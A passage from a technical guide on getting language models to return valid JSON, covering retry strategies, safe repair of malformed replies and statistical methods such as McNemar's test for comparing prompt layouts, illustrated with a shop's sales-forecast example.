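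The model repeated itself less but did not solve more tasks. In one task, it had to save a converted distance to a file and wrote the number as `str(54.6806)`, which the tool rejected. It made the same call five times in a row, even when the prompt only described the failure, because the rest of the prompt still led to that call. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message to it. A description can also omit details the model needs to correct a particular value. None of these remedies addresses the 18% of the model's actions that were prose where the program expected a call.

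Task success was highest with the "do not repeat" instruction, although the instruction's effect on repeats could be due to chance. Gumaan has no explanation for the gain. Gumaan writes in one passage that the description raised task success and the instruction increased repetition, but the paper's table shows neither effect.

### Starting again from the original prompt

Deleting the attempt works better when the software samples tokens at random. Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this with sampling on 378 short programming tasks. (This is not the Verma who tested nine hosted models.) After a failure, the program either sent the original prompt again or added the failed program, with or without the test results. The table shows how many tasks three Qwen models had solved after up to eight retries:

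| Model size | Original prompt only | Failed program and a notice | Failed program and test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

When the failed program was in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% without it. Including the test results made no measurable difference compared with only telling the model that it had failed. The harm from including the failed program was smaller in models that solved more tasks on the first try, and by 7 billion parameters it could have been due to chance. Two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, showed the same pattern.

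Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, presents a mathematical model of the problem. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every later attempt has the failed one in its prompt and succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀) · [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applies this to a coding agent from Verdent, which fixed 76.1% of a set of real software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have fixed 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the observed 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%.

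However, Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2%, so the match is automatic. The gap may also have nothing to do with the prompt. The issues left after a first attempt tend to be the hard ones, so later attempts would succeed less often even from a clean prompt. Yang's comparison with another agent, USEagent, which started afresh on each attempt, supports this explanation. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Yang attributes that larger gap to task difficulty. The advice to clear the prompt before every retry follows from the assumption that p₁ is lower than p₀, which these data don't establish.

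### Larger models

Hosted models usually recover even when the failed reply stays in the context. In the nine-model study, the retry loop kept each failed reply as an assistant message and put the validation errors in a user message after it, according to the code Amit Verma published. The models eventually repaired 679 of 704 failed first replies. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, they repaired 228 of 229. The one exception came from GPT-4o mini, which used up its retries even though every error message included the pattern the model had to follow.

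Retrying with the same prompt can help with a mistake that a model makes occasionally, but not with one it makes consistently. All 166 of Haiku's first replies at the first step had a code fence. These replies came from only 68 different prompts, because some questions came up in several runs, and the repeated prompts produced a fence every time. Another try with an unchanged prompt would almost certainly have produced a fence again. When the prompt included the failed reply and the error, about half of Haiku's second replies passed.

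Model size alone doesn't prevent errors from carrying over. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks, models made more errors when the prompt contained their earlier errors. Larger models without reasoning also showed this effect, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers that seven open models gave to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because each question has only a few wrong choices.

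Recent models also differ in how often they repeat a failed strategy. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested command-line agents after something in their environment had changed. GPT-5.5 repeated a failed strategy at least once in 9.8% of runs, and Grok-4.20 did so in 40.7%. After one repeat, GPT-5.5 repeated again at the next step 9% of the time, and Grok-4.20 did so 45% of the time. The study measured repeated strategies rather than repeated formats, and no study cited here tests a current hosted model by comparing retries that include the wrongly formatted reply with retries that leave it out.

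### Repairing a reply without guessing

A retry takes time and money, so it makes sense to first try any repairs that code can make safely. Removing a code fence is safe if the program then validates the contents. Completing truncated JSON is riskier. If the shop's reply stops at `{"day": "Friday", "units": 4`, adding a brace makes it valid JSON, but the model may have been about to write 47.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLAR*, use a more conservative method. They had language models draft templates for radiology reports as nested JSON. Of 409 replies from models they ran locally, 115 failed strict parsing:

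| Cause | Replies |
|---|---|
| Truncated | 78 |
| Model started the JSON again partway through | 17 |
| Extra closing brackets | 17 |
| Other syntax errors | 3 |

Their code cuts off an incomplete ending, drops surplus brackets or separates repeated attempts. It keeps only structures that are already complete, never adds a field or value, and checks the result against the schema. If no usable template remains, the reply still counts as a failure. These repairs rescued 12 calls.

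A repaired reply can still have poor content. In repaired replies, 80.7% of the material in the lists of permitted values was duplicated, compared with 5.0% in replies that parsed normally. One list had 1,719 entries but only six different values, probably because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Hu and colleagues therefore also removed the duplicates.

Under these rules, the shop's program would discard the unfinished 4, find "units" missing and reject the reply. It would also reject `- Friday: 47`, because converting that line to an object would require adding both field names and assuming the hyphen is a bullet.

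### What to send on the next attempt

The right response depends on the failure:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Code fence around a valid object | Remove the fence and accept the object |
| Plain list or prose | Retry with a description of the failure |
| Schema violation | Retry and name every broken rule |
| Length limit | Raise the limit or request less, then retry |
| Refusal | Stop and report it |

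For the plain list, the program can send the original prompt again with a few sentences at the end:

```
Forecast the sales for Friday. Reply with exactly one
JSON object and no code fence.

An earlier attempt failed because the program could not
read it as JSON. The reply must start with { and end
with }, and its only fields must be "day" and "units".
```

This changes the prompt without giving the model another list to copy. It states the problem in sentences instead of bullets, and it doesn't quote the failed reply or mention hyphens.

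The message has to name the real violation. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of models that control robots, agents that were told only that an attempt had failed repeated the same mistake, such as leaving a clear lid on a container. Adding the measured error helped GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 recover. For the shop's four-field reply from the previous section, the program can remove the fence before validating, so the message names the abbreviated day and the wrong total instead of a parse error:

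```
An earlier attempt failed two checks. "day" must be a
full weekday name, and "units" must equal "bread" plus
"milk".
```

Keeping the failed reply can make sense when it is long and almost right. If one note in a large object is ten characters over its limit, the developer wants the model to copy the rest, and a fresh reply could introduce new errors. Amit Verma's results suggest that hosted models can usually make such corrections. With a small model, or a reply in entirely the wrong format, the description is safer.

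Two retries are a reasonable limit for the shop. In Yuvraj Verma's tests, about half of the gain from eight retries came from the first two. A second retry should change more than the message. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model wrote code for 225 exercises. Its success rate on the exercises still unsolved fell from 60% on the second try to 20% on the fourth. It then rose to 46% on the fifth, when the program switched on reasoning, even though the remaining exercises were presumably the hardest. The shop could switch on reasoning or use a stronger model for its last attempt.

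If that fails too, the program should notify the owner that it has no forecast for Friday and save all three replies with their errors. If it filled the gap with zero or Thursday's forecast, nobody could distinguish that number from a real prediction in the database.

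## Measuring whether a change made replies more reliable

Getting valid JSON five times in a row after changing a prompt is weak evidence that the change worked, because a prompt that fails on 15% of inputs will still produce five valid replies in a row 44% of the time.

### Comparing two layouts on the same inputs

The shop can test its two layouts on 200 past days. For each day, a script takes the four preceding sales records and requests the forecast twice, once with the records as a plain list and once with them as JSON objects. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the instruction, the length limit, the parser and the schema. Alternating between the layouts is safest because a provider can change its service partway through a test, which Fan suspected had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop counts only first replies, since retries would hide failures.

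Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | JSON records: valid reply | JSON records: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list: valid reply | 166 | 4 |
| Plain list: failure | 24 | 6 |

The plain list failed on 30 days (15%) and the JSON records on 10 (5%). On 172 days the layouts had the same outcome, so those days don't help to decide between them. McNemar's test uses only the other 28. If the layouts were equally reliable, each of those days would be like a coin toss, and the failures would split about evenly. With b for the days on which only the plain list failed and c for the days on which only the JSON records failed, the test statistic is

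χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 4)² / 28 ≈ 14.3

If the two layouts were equally reliable, the probability (p) of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0002. The improvement is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 15.

Pairing matters most when many inputs are hard under both layouts. If both layouts had failed on 60 days instead of 6, the failure rates would be 42% and 32%. A test that treated the two sets of replies as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.04, while McNemar's test would still give 0.0002.

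The formula is too rough when only a few inputs give different outcomes under the two layouts, but the developer can calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If there are five differences and all favor the same layout, p = 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. With six, p is about 0.03, so at least six differences are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing a current model that rarely fails on either layout may therefore require far more than 200 inputs.

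Running 200 different days once each gives more information than running 20 days ten times each. In Amit Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a code fence every time a prompt was repeated, so the repeats added almost no information.

### Small failure rates and several steps

A prompt can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is r, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 valid replies in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an application that makes 10,000 calls a day would have about 100 failures a day. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

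A measured rate above zero needs an interval too. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) checked 481 of the reference answers in *ListQA*, their benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, and found errors in 8. They reported an error rate of 1.7% with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 3.2%, so the true rate could plausibly be almost double the measured one.

Small failure rates also add up when an application makes several calls in a row. If each of three steps succeeds 98% of the time and the failures are independent, all three succeed in about 94% of runs (0.98³). With ten steps, the figure is about 82%. If the steps tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, more runs succeed, up to 98% when the steps always fail together. The developer can measure the actual rate only by testing the whole sequence.

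### Why one prompt is a poor test

McNemar's test can show that one layout did better with a particular prompt, but the result might change with another wording of the instruction or another separator.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much prompt formatting affected the accuracy of the models of the time. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they changed only punctuation, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, for instance by replacing the colon after "Answer" with a dash. For each task, they compared ten random formats and calculated the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and in one case with Llama 2 13B it was 76.

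The prompt format could change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant under McNemar's test on 1,000 questions. A small p-value in one format therefore doesn't show that the result will hold in another.

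These models are now of historical interest, and Sclar and colleagues mostly scored them by which permitted answer they found most probable, so parse failures couldn't occur. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the test on newer models. This table shows the average spread on ten tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | One format at a time | Majority vote across formats |
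|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The two large models were much steadier, although the format still made a difference of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. For the majority vote, the program asks the same question in several formats and takes the most common answer. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, but it multiplies the number of calls.

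Seleznyov and colleagues also compared other remedies on eight small open models and 52 tasks. Batch Calibration worked best. It subtracts each answer's average log-probability over a batch of questions, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain answers. It significantly reduced the spread in six models and raised accuracy in all eight, but it lost much of its advantage when 90% of the questions had the same answer. It also requires a fixed set of answers and access to their probabilities, so it can't stabilise the layout of a JSON reply. Fine-tuning on prompts in varied formats raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread in only one model.

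The models were more sensitive to format when they wrote answers freely than when they ranked the permitted answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with free replies and 1.5 with ranking. Free replies had to match the reference answer exactly after some normalisation, so part of this variation may come from correct answers marked wrong because of unexpected wording.

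The shop can test several versions of the prompt without making more calls. The developer writes five, with different wording and separators, and uses each for 40 of the 200 days. Both requests for a given day use the same version, so the comparison is still paired. If the JSON records help in only one version, the advantage probably depends on something else in that prompt.

### When the parser determines the score

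The measured failure rate also depends on the code that reads the replies. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama 3.1 8B went from 3 successes in 20 attempts to all 20 with a more tolerant parser. If the parser found no array in square brackets, it searched for separate JSON objects in the surrounding text, then for airport codes and probabilities in ordinary sentences. The token limit on replies also rose from 1,024 to 4,096, so the parser doesn't account for the whole gain.

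Neither number measures how well the model can choose destinations. The 3 of 20 counts readable answers as failures, and the 20 of 20 includes replies that no JSON parser would accept. A readable reply could also break the prompt's other rules. Each reply's probabilities were supposed to add up to 1, but only 40% of the 180 replies from nine models had a total between 0.95 and 1.05, and the program rescaled the rest.

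The prompt in this study resembles the shop's. It presented 300 airports as a numbered list and asked for JSON, and some of the failed replies were numbered lists. This is consistent with format copying, but the study didn't present the airports in any other layout, so it can't show that the list was the cause.

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) graded format on a scale instead of choosing between strict and tolerant parsing. The benchmark asked seven models to sort lists and return them as Python lists. Many replies lacked the closing bracket or had an explanation after the list, so Herbold wrote fifteen custom parsers. A valid list scored 1 for format, a list that lacked only its closing bracket 0.75, a list that needed special parsing 0.5, and an unreadable reply 0. Separate scores recorded whether the items were in order and whether the model had added or dropped any.

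On the basic tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o for sorting (0.998 to 0.986), but GPT-4o had the higher total (0.931 to 0.862) because it was better at keeping the original items and producing valid lists. The total is the format score multiplied by the average of the sorting and item-keeping scores, so the ranking depends partly on the somewhat arbitrary decision to deduct a quarter for a missing bracket. A developer whose code can safely add the bracket can use the separate scores to judge the models differently.

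Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges of other models' replies and required each verdict to be in a JSON object. Most models included a valid object somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. Biskupski and Kleber therefore accepted JSON inside other text and kept the 30 models that produced it at least 90% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes omitted closing brackets or put spaces in field names, but they considered it too important to drop, so they made the parser more tolerant. This is reasonable when choosing a judge, but a fair comparison would apply the new parser to every model's replies.

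That first check used only 15 inputs. With one reply per input, a model with a true success rate of 80% would pass the 90% cut-off about one time in six. The inputs were also easier than some of the later ones. Most of the 12 models that reached the final round replied in the right format about 99% of the time. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning about jailbreak attempts, the rate for the open models of up to 32 billion parameters was often 74% to 85%. Test inputs should therefore include the longest and most awkward ones the application will receive.

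### Format errors with and without reasoning

In *ListQA*, the effect of switching on reasoning differed between models. The prompt showed two formats, a plain numbered list and a numbered list with details under each item, and the model had to choose the one that suited the question. The table shows the share of 9,045 replies with no format errors:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
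|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 81.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 70.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 49.8% | 90.0% |

With reasoning turned on, the three commercial models' format scores fell and the five open models' scores rose. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that reasoning makes the commercial models' output more verbose and disrupts its structure. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4 mini well, because its replies with the wrong type of list fell from 21.8% to 17.8%, while those with fewer than three items rose from 14.0% to 21.7%. The benchmark counts a short list as a format error even if its layout is perfect. The model may have left out items it was unsure of, since a larger share of the items it listed were correct.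 Its overall factual accuracy score rose from 27.0% to 36.2%, so a developer who looked only at the format score would have turned off reasoning even though it improved accuracy.

The parser may have contributed to some of the errors. It recognises details only if they start with an asterisk, so a reply with hyphens counts as a plain list. The prompt specified asterisks, but using the wrong bullet is a different fault from choosing the wrong kind of list. The published search pattern also requires a line break before each number, so it would miss the first item in a reply that begins with "1." and count a list of three as too short. The paper's worked examples count every item correctly, so the actual code may handle this case. Reading a few dozen rejected replies is a quick way to find such problems in any test.

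### What to report

A reliability report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For the shop's JSON layout, with invented results after the first attempt as well, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and test dates |
| Prompt | Full text of all five versions |
| Schema and parser | Full schema; the parser removes one code fence |
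| Valid on the first attempt | 190 of 200 (95%, interval 91–97%) |
| Valid after up to two retries | 199 of 200 (99.5%, interval 97.2–99.9%) |
| Within 10% of actual sales | 150 of 199 valid replies (75%, interval 69–81%) |

The first-attempt success rate measures how well the prompt works, and the success rate after retries measures how often the owner gets a forecast. Reporting only the second would hide the extra calls. The report can also break down the failures by category.

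The developer should report accuracy separately from validity because enforcing a schema can make more replies valid but fewer correct. Accuracy among valid replies can also mislead when two layouts fail on different inputs. If the plain list fails mostly on unusual weeks, its valid replies will mostly cover easier weeks, making it look more accurate. The developer should also compare correct forecasts as a share of all requests, here 150 of 200. The report should include the raw replies so that others can score them with a different parser.
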